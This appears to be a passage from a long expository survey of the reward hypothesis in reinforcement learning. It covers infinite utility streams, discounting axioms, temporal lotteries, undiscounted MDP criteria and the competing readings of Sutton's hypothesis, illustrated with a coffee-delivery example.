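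A discounted sum avoids the contradiction because the swap changes its value. With γ = 0.5, moving the raised 1 from period 1 to period 2 lowers the sum by 0.5. The stream y(0.3) has a value of about 1.16 and x(0.45) about 0.67, so the two intervals are not in the order that the proof requires.

### How far Pareto has to be weakened

Basu and Mitra's theorem leaves open whether a weaker Pareto condition would allow a real-valued function. The answer depends on how many periods must improve before a stream has to rank higher, and on which utility levels are possible in a single period. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) reviews several of the results, and Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) fill a remaining gap in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*. Every row of the table also requires the better stream to be no worse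 in any period.

| Periods an improvement must cover before it has to count | When a finitely anonymous real-valued function exists |
|---|---|
| Any one period (strong Pareto) | Never, if there are at least two utility levels |
| Infinitely many periods | Never, if there are at least two utility levels |
| A set of periods whose share of the total tends to 1 | Only if there are finitely many levels |
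| All but finitely many periods | Only if the levels contain no copy of the integers |
| Every period | Only if the levels contain no copy of the integers |

A copy of the integers is an increasing sequence of levels with no lowest or highest level, such as …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …. The levels contain such a sequence if a day's coffee can be any amount from 0 to 3 cups, but not if the colleague drinks only whole cups.

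Dubey and Laguzzi construct a function for the cases in which one exists. When each day's coffee is a whole number of cups from 0 to 3, the function ranks the schedule with fewer zero-cup days higher. If both schedules have the same finite number of those days, the one with fewer one-cup days ranks higher, and so on up the levels. If the comparison reaches a level at which both have infinitely many days, they rank equally. Every schedule has some level that occurs infinitely often, so its rank depends only on a short list of finite counts. There are only countably many such lists, so real numbers can represent their order.

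Dubey and Laguzzi's function has serious drawbacks. It ranks a cup every second day as equal to three cups every second day, because both schedules have infinitely many empty days. It also ranks one cup a day after two empty days above three cups a day after three empty days. Dubey and Laguzzi show that their function is stationary and recommend stationarity as a guarantee of time consistency, but by Halevy's definitions it guarantees this only if time invariance also holds.

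### Complete rankings that nobody can describe

A ranking does not have to be numerical. In *Equity Among Generations*, Svensson (1980) proved that a complete and transitive ranking can satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto.

His construction starts with the comparisons that the two conditions force. One stream is better than another if some finite reordering of it is at least as good in every period and better in at least one. This leaves most pairs unranked. A theorem that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930 extends the partial ranking to a complete one. Roughly, one takes an unranked pair, ranks it arbitrarily, adds every comparison that follows by transitivity, and moves on to another pair. Because there are uncountably many pairs to rank and no rule for ranking them, the proof relies on the axiom of choice, which allows one to pick an element from each of infinitely many sets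 at once without a rule.

Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that such a ranking cannot be explicitly described. Zame confirmed this with an argument about random streams. The argument starts with a ranking of streams of 0s and 1s that satisfies both conditions and is measurable, meaning that the comparison between two random streams has well-defined probabilities. A separate fair coin toss determines each entry of two streams, x and y.

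Reordering finitely many entries does not affect how x and y compare, so by the Hewitt–Savage law, a theorem of probability, the probability that x is better than y is either 0 or 1. By symmetry, y is better than x with the same probability. They cannot both be better, so both probabilities are 0, and the two streams are equally good with probability 1. Flipping the first entry of x gives another sequence of fair coin tosses, so with probability 1 it too is as good as y, and hence as good as x. But under strong Pareto, one of x and its flipped version is strictly better than the other. This contradiction shows that no such ranking is measurable.

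Robert Solovay had already built a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. It satisfies the standard axioms, with dependent choice in place of the stronger axiom of choice. Dependent choice is enough for almost all of economics and classical analysis, but no ranking of this kind exists in Solovay's model. Zame also proved that, even with the axiom of choice, no formula can be proved to define a ranking that satisfies both conditions.

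Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He considered streams of 0s and 1s and required the ranking to count an improvement only if it covers infinitely many periods. From any complete ranking of this kind, he built a non-Ramsey set, which is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it. Nobody can prove that such a collection exists without the axiom of choice.

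Zame wrongly claimed that any ranking with these properties must leave almost all pairs of streams equally good. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen, 2025) gives a counterexample by changing Svensson's construction so that two streams tie only if one is a finite reordering of the other. Two random streams almost never have this relation, so the ranking strictly compares almost every pair. Zame's other theorems stand, because their proofs use the claim only for measurable rankings, for which it is true.

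### What the usual criteria give up

Each of the usual ways of totalling reward escapes the theorems by violating at least one of the conditions.

| Criterion | Finite anonymity | Strong Pareto | Compares every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average reward | Yes | No | Only streams that have a long-run average |
| Overtaking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Svensson's rankings | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without an explicit description |

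Improvements in finitely many periods don't change the long-run average, and even an improvement in every period may not raise it. A schedule of 1 cup of coffee, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on has a long-run average of 0, the same as a schedule with no coffee at all.

Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, still defends the average. He argues that continuity and completeness matter in practice, so it is better to weaken Pareto slightly. His version requires a strict preference only if every period improves by at least some fixed amount. The long-run average is the only criterion that satisfies this version together with finite anonymity, continuity, a limited form of additivity and conditions on how finite horizons relate to the endless one.

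Some streams have no long-run average. If one day with coffee is followed by two without, four with, eight without and so on, the fraction of days with coffee keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Nakamura extends the average to all bounded streams, but his extension uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, whose usual proof relies on the axiom of choice.

Bowling and colleagues compare policies using the overtaking criterion, which ranks one stream at least as high as another if its running total is, from some point on, always at least as large. The criterion satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto, but it leaves some simple pairs unranked. Suppose a coffee machine makes nothing on its first day, two cups on its second, and continues to alternate. You can start it today, or buy one cup today and start the machine tomorrow. The criterion cannot rank these options because the one with the larger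 running total changes every day.

| Running total after day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a cup first: (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Start today: (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The total from buying a cup first is one cup ahead on every odd day and one cup behind on every even day. Neither option's total stays ahead, so neither option is better, but they are not equally good either.

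Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero proved in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (2007) that no real-valued function preserves the overtaking criterion.

A free ultrafilter can fill these gaps, but only arbitrarily. It consistently classifies every set of whole numbers as large or small, so that exactly one of any set and its complement is large and no finite set is. Lauwers shows that a ranking is complete and satisfies both conditions if it ranks one stream at least as high as another whenever its running total is at least as great on a large set of days. The ranking of the coffee machine's two schedules then depends on whether the odd days or the even days form the large set. Ultrafilters of both kinds exist, and nothing about the schedules determines which one to use.

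*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) develops this approach into a way of assigning totals to endless streams. The totals are hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones, so they do not contradict Basu and Mitra's theorem. Unlike the overtaking criterion, they let one calculate differences and ratios between streams and compare uncertain prospects. Keeping only the comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter gives the overtaking criterion again.

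### Undiscounted criteria that always have a best policy

An agent needs to rank only the streams that its policies can produce. Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, uses this restriction to justify two undiscounted criteria from the 1960s. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Jonsson assumes finitely many states and actions and considers stationary policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. The expected rewards from such a policy are a repeating cycle plus a remainder that shrinks fast enough to have a finite sum.

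A decision process of this kind can still lack a best policy under the overtaking criterion. Suppose the colleague can buy c cups instead of one before starting the machine. The lead of buying first over starting today then alternates between c and c − 2, so for any c between 0 and 2 neither option overtakes the other. Jonsson uses a nearly identical example. The average reward criterion does compare the two options, but it rates them as equally good even if c is a thousand, because both average one cup a day.

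*Average overtaking*, which Arthur Veinott introduced in 1966, takes the long-run average of the lead. Here that average is c − 1, so buying first is better if c is above 1 and worse if c is below 1.

*1-optimality*, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962, compares discounted sums as γ approaches 1. Buying first is ahead by c − 0.947 at γ = 0.9 and by c − 0.995 at γ = 0.99. In the limit it is ahead by c − 1, the same as under average overtaking. The two criteria agree in every finite decision process, and each such process has a stationary policy that is optimal under both.

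Jonsson asks whether any other undiscounted criterion could do as well. He imposes five axioms on a ranking, which may be incomplete:

- strong Pareto
- finite anonymity
- Koopmans' stationarity
- if replacing everything after step n with zeros makes u better than v for every large enough n, then u is at least as good as v
- adding the same stream to both u and v does not change how they compare

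He proves that if a ranking satisfies these axioms, any policy that is best among the stationary policies is also best under average overtaking.

The proof reduces comparing two streams to comparing one stream with a delayed copy of itself. Let u and v be streams with the same long-run average, and let σ be the stream whose nth entry is the total of u minus the total of v through step n. Then u − v = σ − (0, σ), where (0, σ) is σ delayed by one step, with a 0 in front. By the last axiom, u is at least as good as v exactly when σ is at least as good as (0, σ). The axioms imply that this can happen only if the average of σ is at least 0, and average overtaking compares u and v by this same average. If u and v have different long-run averages, the axioms imply that the one with the higher average is better.

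These axioms do not determine the ranking completely, since the overtaking criterion satisfies all five. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017, preprint) gives two ways to complete them. The first is to require the ranking to compare all the streams that stationary policies produce, and to add a form of continuity. The second is to keep only strong Pareto and the last axiom, and to add a compensation principle, under which receiving a stream's long-run average for one step exactly makes up for delaying the stream by that step. The machine averages one cup a day, so buying one cup today and starting the machine tomorrow is exactly as good as starting it today. Both sets of axioms give average overtaking on the streams from stationary policies.

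Average overtaking therefore combines stationarity with equal treatment of all times, a combination that Koopmans' postulates rule out. It compares long-run averages first and uses the average lead only to break ties, so a thousand extra cups today cannot make up for losing a tenth of a cup every day forever. But if rewards can take any real value, no utility function can represent this ranking, because a single real number for each stream cannot capture both comparisons.

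Jonsson's axioms also rule out risk aversion, because they apply to streams of expected rewards. An even chance of 1 or 4 cups has an expected value of 2.5 cups, so strong Pareto requires the colleague to prefer it to a certain 2 cups. Jonsson accepts that this is inappropriate for anyone risk-averse.

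## 1975 to 2013: Adding risk to preferences over time

Sutton's hypothesis is about the expected value of total reward, so a theorem about it has to start from preferences over uncertain streams, which Koopmans' axioms don't cover.

Suppose the colleague scores two-day coffee schedules by U = x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the cups on each day. Scoring them by the square root of U, or by its square, ranks the schedules in the same order. Now suppose the colleague faces two gambles, each decided by a coin flip. In the first, the colleague gets two cups on both days or none on either. In the second, the colleague gets two cups on one day and none on the other, and the coin decides which day. The table gives the expected score of each gamble.

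| Score | (2, 2) or (0, 0) | (2, 0) or (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| √U | 0.87 | 1.21 |
| U² | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The three scores rank all certain schedules the same way but rank the gambles in three different ways. Kochov (2015), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility*, calls a preference for the second gamble intertemporal hedging, because good luck on one day makes up for bad luck on the other. Under expected discounted utility, the two gambles are always equally good.

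### Planning with a ranking alone

Dynamic programming breaks a long decision problem into single steps, usually by computing a numerical value for each state. In 1975 Matthew Sobel showed that part of the theory holds without these values. He assumed only a ranking of plans and proved that if a best policy exists, some stationary policy is best.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives a short proof from similar axioms. The proof assumes that the ranking of plans from a given state doesn't depend on the date or the past. It also assumes dynamic consistency, which means that an agent prefers one plan to another before a step if and only if it prefers that plan after the step.

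Let P be a best policy, which may act differently at different times, and let a be the rule it uses on its first step. A new plan uses a for one step and then starts P from the beginning. After that step, restarting P is at least as good as continuing it, because P is best from every state. By dynamic consistency, the new plan is also at least as good as P before the step. Repeating the argument shows that using a for any number of steps, and then P, is also best.

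The proof needs horizon continuity to replace "any number of steps" with "for ever". This is the condition that the value of following a policy for a finite number of steps approaches the value of following it for ever as the number of steps grows. Sobel's counterpart was an axiom he called countable transitivity. *Axioms and Examples Related to Ordinal Dynamic Programming* later generalized several of his results.

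An agent can therefore have a simple best policy even if nobody has found a reward that expresses its goal. Finding such a reward requires stronger assumptions about risk.

### Temporal lotteries

Suppose someone has an even chance of winning a prize on day 3, and nothing happens to her on days 1 and 2. The organizers toss a coin on the evening of day 1 or day 2 and tell her the result at once. She cannot act on the news, but she hates suspense, so she prefers the early toss.

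Both arrangements give the history (nothing, nothing, prize) with probability 1/2 and (nothing, nothing, nothing) with probability 1/2, so they are the same lottery over histories. Any utility function over these histories gives them the same expected utility, so none can express her preference.

Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for people like her. The objects they rank are temporal lotteries, which are probability trees that show when each piece of uncertainty resolves. The value of a tree comes from a recursion like Koopmans', with an expected value inside it:

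value today = W(today's outcome, expected value tomorrow).

W increases in its second argument but need not be linear in it. Suppose the prize has value 1, no prize has value 0, and a day with no payoff is worth W(x) if the expected value at the end of it is x. With W(x) = x², the late toss gives an expected value of 0.5 at the end of day 2, so day 2 is worth 0.25 and day 1 is worth 0.0625. After the early toss, day 2 is worth either 1 or 0, which averages to 0.5, so day 1 is worth 0.25.

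| W(x) | Toss on day 1 | Toss on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| √x | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 0.9x | 0.405 | 0.405 |

A person prefers early news if the curve bends upwards, prefers late news if it bends downwards, and is indifferent to timing if it is straight. Kreps and Porteus proved that if a person is always indifferent to timing, the recursion reduces to ordinary expected utility.

This preference is different from wanting early news for its practical use. If the prize were a holiday and early news let her book time off work, the two arrangements would lead to different histories, and an ordinary utility function could assign a higher value to the early toss.

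One could also try to repair the description by recording the news in the history. "Told on day 1" and "told on day 2" would then be different transitions, and early news could earn its own reward. This works for the single coin toss, but not if her suspense depends on the odds, because someone who wins after an even chance and someone who wins after a 99% chance can have the same history. Pitis raises a related problem with ranking histories, which is that they leave out what could have happened.

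### One function for both time and risk

Economists had another reason to use the recursion of Kreps and Porteus. A person's dislike of gambles can differ from her dislike of uneven consumption over time, but under expected discounted utility the curvature of a single function u determines both.

Larry Epstein, Stanley Zin and Philippe Weil developed a popular special case of the recursion, with one parameter for aversion to risk and another for aversion to variation in consumption over time. Together, the two parameters also determine whether the person prefers to learn outcomes early or late. If the aversion to risk is stronger, the person prefers to learn them early, whether or not the modeler intended this.

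Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, describe this as a conflict between three properties: keeping to one's plans, having separate attitudes to time and risk, and being indifferent to when risk resolves. Standard models cannot have all three for every choice. One older model replaces each future day's gamble with an equally good certain amount and then discounts those amounts. It has the last two properties, but a person who follows it may abandon her plans as the uncertainty resolves. Kubler and colleagues show that an investor with suitable tastes keeps to her plans if, at each date, her best portfolio is worth the same certain return in every situation she might face.

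The evidence on whether people care when risk is resolved is mixed. Epstein, Emmanuel Farhi and Tomasz Strzalecki calculated in 2014 that, in a well-known model of asset prices, people would give up about 30% of their lifetime consumption to resolve all risk early, even though they could not use the information. The three researchers considered this implausible. As Kubler and colleagues report, a 2022 experiment by Thomas Meissner and Philipp Pfeiffer found that roughly 40% of subjects were indifferent to timing. The amounts subjects would pay for early news were negatively correlated with the amounts the model predicted from their attitudes to time and risk. Many people therefore seem to care about timing, but this model does not predict which ones. Expected cumulative reward leaves out this concern unless the transitions themselves record whatever the person cares about.

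### Why the discount factor depends on the outcome

If someone is indifferent to timing, the vNM axioms and Koopmans' stationarity together determine the form of their utility function. R. F. Meyer reached this result in 1976 and Epstein in 1983. The main step uses only the fact that vNM utility functions are unique up to a positive affine transformation.

Let U be a vNM utility function over whole streams, and fix a first outcome x. We can rank lotteries over what comes next on their own, in which case the expected value of U(rest) represents the ranking. We can also rank them with x in front, in which case the expected value of U(x, rest) represents it. Stationarity, applied to lotteries, requires the two rankings to be the same. U(rest) and U(x, rest) are then two vNM utility functions for one ranking, so each is a positive affine transformation of the other:

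U(x, rest) = r(x) + β(x) × U(rest), with β(x) > 0.

Applying the equation again to the rest of the stream gives

U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = r(x₁) + β(x₁)r(x₂) + β(x₁)β(x₂)r(x₃) + ⋯.

The reward r depends only on the latest outcome, which makes it a Markov reward. The discount factor β also depends on that outcome. Both can be measured with two reference continuations, one with utility 0 and the other with utility 1. The reward r(x) is the utility of x followed by the first continuation, and β(x) is how much that utility rises when the second continuation replaces the first.

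This argument fails without risk. If two utility functions are only known to rank riskless continuations the same way, any increasing function can relate them, which is why Koopmans' aggregator V could take so many forms. The argument also requires indifference to when risk is resolved, because it treats a coin tossed after x as the same lottery as one tossed before x.

The condition excludes the square root of U from the start of this section. Suppose one option is a certain cup tomorrow, and the other is a coin toss that gives either two cups on each of the next two days or none at all. On their own, the first scores 1 and the second 0.87. If two cups today are added before each option, and all later days are discounted by a further half, the first scores √2.5, or 1.58, and the second scores the average of √3.5 and √2, which is 1.64. The colleague now prefers the coin toss, so these preferences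 violate stationarity for lotteries, although they satisfy it for streams without risk. Kochov warns that several models in economics have the same defect when expected utility is added to them.

The condition also distinguishes the two features of the colleague's taste that the vNM axioms could not. It allows a late cup to be worth less than an early one, but it rules out the dislike of a second cup, because that dislike reverses the ranking of "deliver" and "wait" after a delivery.

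For preferences like these, *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) adds a memory to the state. Two histories that end in the same physical state share a memory if the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and remains so after any further step added to both. This is the smallest memory that lets one evaluate plans recursively.

### What the reward means when discounting varies

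The coffee example with changing discount factors, in which U(a, x) = f(a) × (U(x) − 1), has the form that Meyer and Epstein derived, with discount factor f(a) and reward −f(a). The example also shows that the reward loses some of its usual meaning.

Adding a constant k to every utility does not change the preferences or the discount factors, but it adds k × (1 − β(x)) to the reward for x. This shift is the same for every x if the discount factor is constant, but otherwise it can change the order of the rewards.

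| Cups in the day | Discount factor | Reward | Reward after subtracting 1 from all utilities | Reward after subtracting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

A reward alone doesn't show whether an outcome is good. All three columns of rewards describe a colleague who prefers three cups to none. In the middle column, every day has the same reward, and the preference comes entirely from the discount factors. Every stream has a negative utility on this scale, so a day with three cups is better only because it shrinks the negative total to come. In the last column, the day with three cups has the lower reward.

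Hedging reveals whether the discount factor varies. Take two first outcomes x and y and two continuations c and d. A coin can pair x with c and y with d, or it can pair x with d and y with c. Under the formula above, the first gamble is better than the second by

½ × [β(x) − β(y)] × [U(c) − U(d)].

This is zero in every case only if β is constant. In the coffee example, a coin that gives either three cups every day or no coffee ever is worth −5. A coin that gives either three cups today and none afterwards, or none today and three cups every day afterwards, is worth −3.4. The colleague prefers the second coin, which is a hedge, because good days have smaller discount factors.

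People may also hedge because they do not know the probabilities. A cautious person may consider several probabilities possible and judge each plan by the least favourable one. This violates independence, so the vNM theorem does not apply. Kochov proves that the form r(x) + β(x)U(rest) still holds for streams without uncertainty, assuming stationarity for uncertain streams, continuity, and tastes that do not depend on which event occurs. Outcome-dependent discounting therefore does not require the vNM axioms.

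Kochov also shows how to tell the two causes apart. Suppose the amount of a payment is fixed and only its date is uncertain, as with a tax refund that might arrive this month or next. Outcome-dependent discounting cannot explain hedging against uncertainty about the date, so someone who hedges this way must be unsure of the probabilities.

### Why bounded utility keeps the discount factor at or below 1

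The affine step shows that β(x) is positive but sets no upper limit. Meyer and Epstein obtained an upper limit by assuming that the preferences cover every possible stream and that utility is bounded.

Suppose β(x) were above 1 for some outcome x. If the utilities of two continuations differ by D, putting x in front of both changes the difference to β(x)D. Putting x in front n times makes it β(x)ⁿD, which grows without limit. With β(x) = 1.1 and D = 1, the difference is about 2.6 after 10 repetitions and about 13,800 after 100. Differences between bounded utilities cannot grow without limit, so β(x) is at most 1.

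Kochov also excludes β(x) = 1 by assuming a stronger form of continuity, which requires streams that agree for enough periods to have nearly equal utility. If β(x) were 1, the utilities of the two streams would differ by D no matter how many periods they agreed for.

The weak point of the argument is its use of a stream in which x repeats endlessly. Pitis objects that a chess player need not have preferences about the same opening move repeated endlessly, because no game can contain it. If preferences cover only what can happen in some environment, the bound no longer follows, and a discount factor may exceed 1 on some steps as long as later factors compensate.

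### Sobel's theorem on risk neutrality

Sobel returned to the subject in 2013 because most uses of discounting involve risk, while the best-known axioms for it do not. He treated random streams as vectors, which one can add, subtract and multiply by numbers, and imposed four axioms on a ranking of them. The first three require the ranking to be complete and transitive, to be continuous, and not to rank all streams equally. The fourth, which is more unusual, is *decomposition*: if receiving the difference X − Y is at least as good as receiving nothing, then X is at least as good as Y.

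These axioms imply a unique set of discount factors for which comparing two random streams amounts to comparing their discounted totals, which are also random. If a vNM utility function also represents the ranking, it must be affine, so the person is risk-neutral and cares only about the expected total.

The reason is easiest to see if the converse of decomposition also holds, so that X is at least as good as Y exactly when X − Y is at least as good as nothing. Let G be a bet that gives the colleague an extra cup on heads and takes one away on tails. The opposite bet, −G, gives the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so under the vNM axioms G and −G are equally good.

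If G were worse than nothing, then nothing minus G, which is −G, would be at least as good as nothing. This is a contradiction, because −G is exactly as good as G. If G were better than nothing, decomposition would make −G no better than nothing, which is also a contradiction. So the bet G is exactly as good as no bet. Adding two cups to both sides shows that an even chance of one or three cups is exactly as good as two cups for certain.

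Decomposition and its converse together amount to Jonsson's condition that adding the same stream to both sides leaves a comparison unchanged, so they too poorly describe anyone who finds a third cup less valuable than a first. The form that Meyer and Epstein derived can describe such a person, because r can be any function of the number of cups. Sobel's conclusion is harmless if the quantities in the stream are already rewards, since maximizing expected cumulative reward means being risk-neutral about reward.

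Sobel (2024) states explicitly that, given the four axioms, the utility function can be taken to be linear if and only if the converse of decomposition also holds. The four axioms alone give a utility function that applies a linear function to the stream, then applies to the result a second function that never decreases but may be flat in places.

For example, suppose the colleague prefers a higher expected discounted total up to 10 cups and considers anything beyond that equally good. Decomposition holds, but its converse fails because ten cups are as good as twelve, while the difference, a loss of two cups, is worse than zero cups. Discounting can therefore hold without risk neutrality.

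## 2004 to 2021: The hypothesis stated informally and the readings it received

Sutton published his one-sentence hypothesis on a web page in 2004. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, discussed it in an online lecture, which Abel and colleagues date to 2017. In 2018 Sutton and Andrew Barto included it in the second edition of the field's standard textbook, where they credit Littman with suggesting the idea. The wording hardly changed, so the debate has mostly been about what the hypothesis's phrases mean.

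The early case for the hypothesis was practical. Researchers had taught robots to walk by rewarding forward motion, and programs to play chess by rewarding wins. Bochman (2022), in *Markov Decision Processes*, summarizes a lecture in which Littman adapted the proverb about teaching a man to fish. Littman compared giving the man a fish to traditional programming, and teaching him to fish to supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. He compared reinforcement learning to giving the man a need for fish and leaving him to work out how to get some.

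Littman also had doubts. He thought maximizing total reward could not capture risk aversion or a wish for varied behaviour. He added that good people do not pursue one goal single-mindedly and may need time to find out what their goals should be.

In 2021 Sutton and three colleagues proposed that maximizing reward is enough to explain intelligence, which Bowling and colleagues treat as a separate hypothesis.

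### A reward and the preference it stands for

Littman described two common ways to reward an agent for reaching a goal. If the office robot has to deliver a single cup, a goal reward gives it 1 when it delivers the cup and 0 on every other step. An action penalty gives it −1 on every step until it delivers the cup.

| Step of the delivery | Goal reward, γ = 0.9 | Action penalty, γ = 0.9 | Goal reward, no discounting | Action penalty, no discounting |
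|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.73 | −2.71 | 1 | −3 |
| 11 | 0.35 | −6.51 | 1 | −10 |
| Never | 0 | −10 | 0 | −∞ |

With discounting, the total penalty is always ten times the total goal reward, minus ten. This is a positive affine transformation, so the two rewards express the same preferences over all lotteries. Without discounting, their preferences differ. The goal reward no longer favors faster delivery, and the penalty gives an expected total of −∞ to any policy that might never deliver, whether the chance of that is 1% or 50%. Littman mentioned both problems.

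*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes this relation using the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but mean the same thing. In their account, a reward function is the written form of a goal, and a preference relation over policies is its meaning. But a preference relation does not determine a reward function, because one must also decide how rewards combine over time and across random outcomes.

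In 1999 Andrew Ng and two colleagues showed that, for any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward for each step preserves the best behaviour. If Φ is 10 before the delivery and 0 afterwards, this turns ten times the goal reward into the action penalty. The reward for each step before the delivery changes by 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the reward for the delivery step changes by −10, which cancels the original reward of 10.

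Other changes can alter the goal by accident. Abel and Ho describe a runner training for a marathon who rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. Unless she also penalizes herself for getting slower, she earns the most reward by slowing down and improving again, over and over.

### A goal as one policy

The simplest reading of "goals and purposes" is that a goal is a behaviour, or one particular policy. Researchers often compare rewards in a similar way. Abel and colleagues describe a classical view in which two reward functions are equivalent if they make the same policies optimal.

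On this reading the hypothesis is trivially true if the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The designer gives a reward of +1 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for any other action. Following the policy then yields a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + ⋯ = 1/(1 − γ), and no other policy can exceed this because no single reward is above 1. A wrong action on step k lowers the total by 2γᵏ⁻¹. With γ = 0.9, one mistake on step 3 lowers it from 10 to 8.38.

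A policy that differs only in a state the agent never reaches is a small exception, because it earns just as much. Comparing the policies from every state, not just the starting state, removes the exception.

Both provisos matter. Suppose the colleague in the one-state kitchen wants a cup on every second step, or wants the robot to toss a coin at each step. If delivering earns more reward than waiting, delivering every time is better than either policy, and if it earns less, never delivering is better. If the rewards are equal, all policies tie. No Markov reward can therefore make alternating or tossing a coin the only best policy, which supports Littman's doubt about varied behaviour.

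Bowling and colleagues object that this reading leaves too little for intelligence to do. If the goal is already a policy, the agent only has to carry it out or express it in another form. To write the +1 and −1 rewards for chess, a designer would have to know the right move in every position, whereas a reward for winning requires knowing only the rules. A designer who already knew the right moves would not need a program that learns.

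### A goal as a set or ranking of policies

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who wants an agent, Bob, to do something. They separate the question of what Alice's task is from the question of which signal can convey it to Bob, and suggest that reward is an answer to the second. *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), a set of slides about this work, restates the hypothesis as a claim that a single counterexample can refute, namely that for any task and any environment, some reward function realizes the task.

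"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (2021) argues that a single best policy doesn't describe a task fully enough. Suppose an agent moves around a small grid, a standard test environment, with a goal in one square and fire in another. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. The person setting the task may care about that difference, so the paper considers three richer kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories of a fixed length. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

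For a set of acceptable policies, the answer also depends on what "acceptable" means. Suppose the robot alternates between two floors and the colleagues want it to deliver on at least one of them. Three policies are acceptable: delivering on both floors, only on the first, or only on the second. With a reward of 1 for each delivery and γ = 0.9, they earn 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and never delivering earns 0. This reward is sufficient if every acceptable policy only has to earn more than every unacceptable one.

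No Markov reward works if the acceptable policies must also be equally good. For delivering on both floors to tie with delivering only on the first, delivering and waiting must earn the same reward on the second floor. By the same argument, they must earn the same reward on the first floor. Never delivering, which is unacceptable, then ties with the acceptable policies. If the colleagues want coffee on exactly one floor, no Markov reward works, whether or not the acceptable policies must be equally good.

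Alice can check whether a reward exists for her task. For each policy, she calculates how often it takes each action in each state, weighting later steps less according to the discount factor. The policy's value is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that state. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

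Abel and colleagues ran this check on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. The proportion of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Failures therefore also occur outside specially constructed cases, although a random set of policies may not resemble anything a person would want.

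"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also shows that for some tasks, a reward can express the task in each of several environments, but no single reward expresses it in all of them. Someone who expects a goal to have one reward everywhere will therefore find more counterexamples to the hypothesis than someone who allows a new reward for each environment.

### A goal as a ranking of lotteries

Bowling and colleagues avoid this dependence by defining a goal as a ranking of lotteries, independent of the environment. They argue that this leaves the agent the substantive task of discovering which behaviour produces good histories in its environment. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also start from Sutton's sentence and use the vNM axioms as a principled way to study it.

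On this reading, the answer depends on which axioms the ranking satisfies, and a Markov reward requires more than the vNM axioms. Researchers can agree on this and still disagree about the hypothesis. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* rejects it because no scalar Markov reward can express certain tasks that involve several objectives, risk aversion, or what could happen as well as what does. Bowling and colleagues specify which preferences a reward can express, without calling the hypothesis simply true or false.

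The readings differ partly in how they interpret the word "all". If every natural-sounding task counts as a goal, a few counterexamples are enough to refute the hypothesis. Someone who thinks that a goal must satisfy the axioms can reply that the counterexamples are not coherent goals, but the strength of that reply depends on how well each axiom can be justified.

### Who computes the reward

Sutton's sentence describes the reward as "received" without specifying where it comes from. Bowling and colleagues distinguish subjective goals, where the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, from objective goals, where someone else, such as the designer, observes what happens and supplies the reward.

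Suppose the goal is for the colleague to drink as much coffee as possible, but the robot leaves each cup on a desk and never sees whether the colleague drinks it. The robot records the same transition, d, whether the colleague drinks the coffee or lets it go cold, so no reward computed from the robot's transitions can distinguish the two cases. A designer who sees the desk can give a reward of 1 if the colleague drinks the coffee and 0 if it goes cold. The hypothesis then holds for the designer's goal, although the robot could not compute the reward itself.

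The subjective reading suits an agent with desires of its own, and the objective reading suits most engineering. Abel and colleagues point out that Alice, who sets the task, may know far more about it than Bob, the learning agent, can perceive. By convention, researchers treat the calculation of reward as part of the environment, even when it happens inside a robot's body, because an agent that could change the calculation at will could change its own task.

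There is also a philosophical question about what reward is. De Font Reaulx contrasts the view that reward is the signal itself with the view that it is the satisfaction of what someone wants for its own sake. If reward is the signal, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces it, which most people would consider a disorder. If reward is the satisfaction of goals, one must explain where the goals come from. Using reward to explain what goals are would then be circular, although reward could still represent them.

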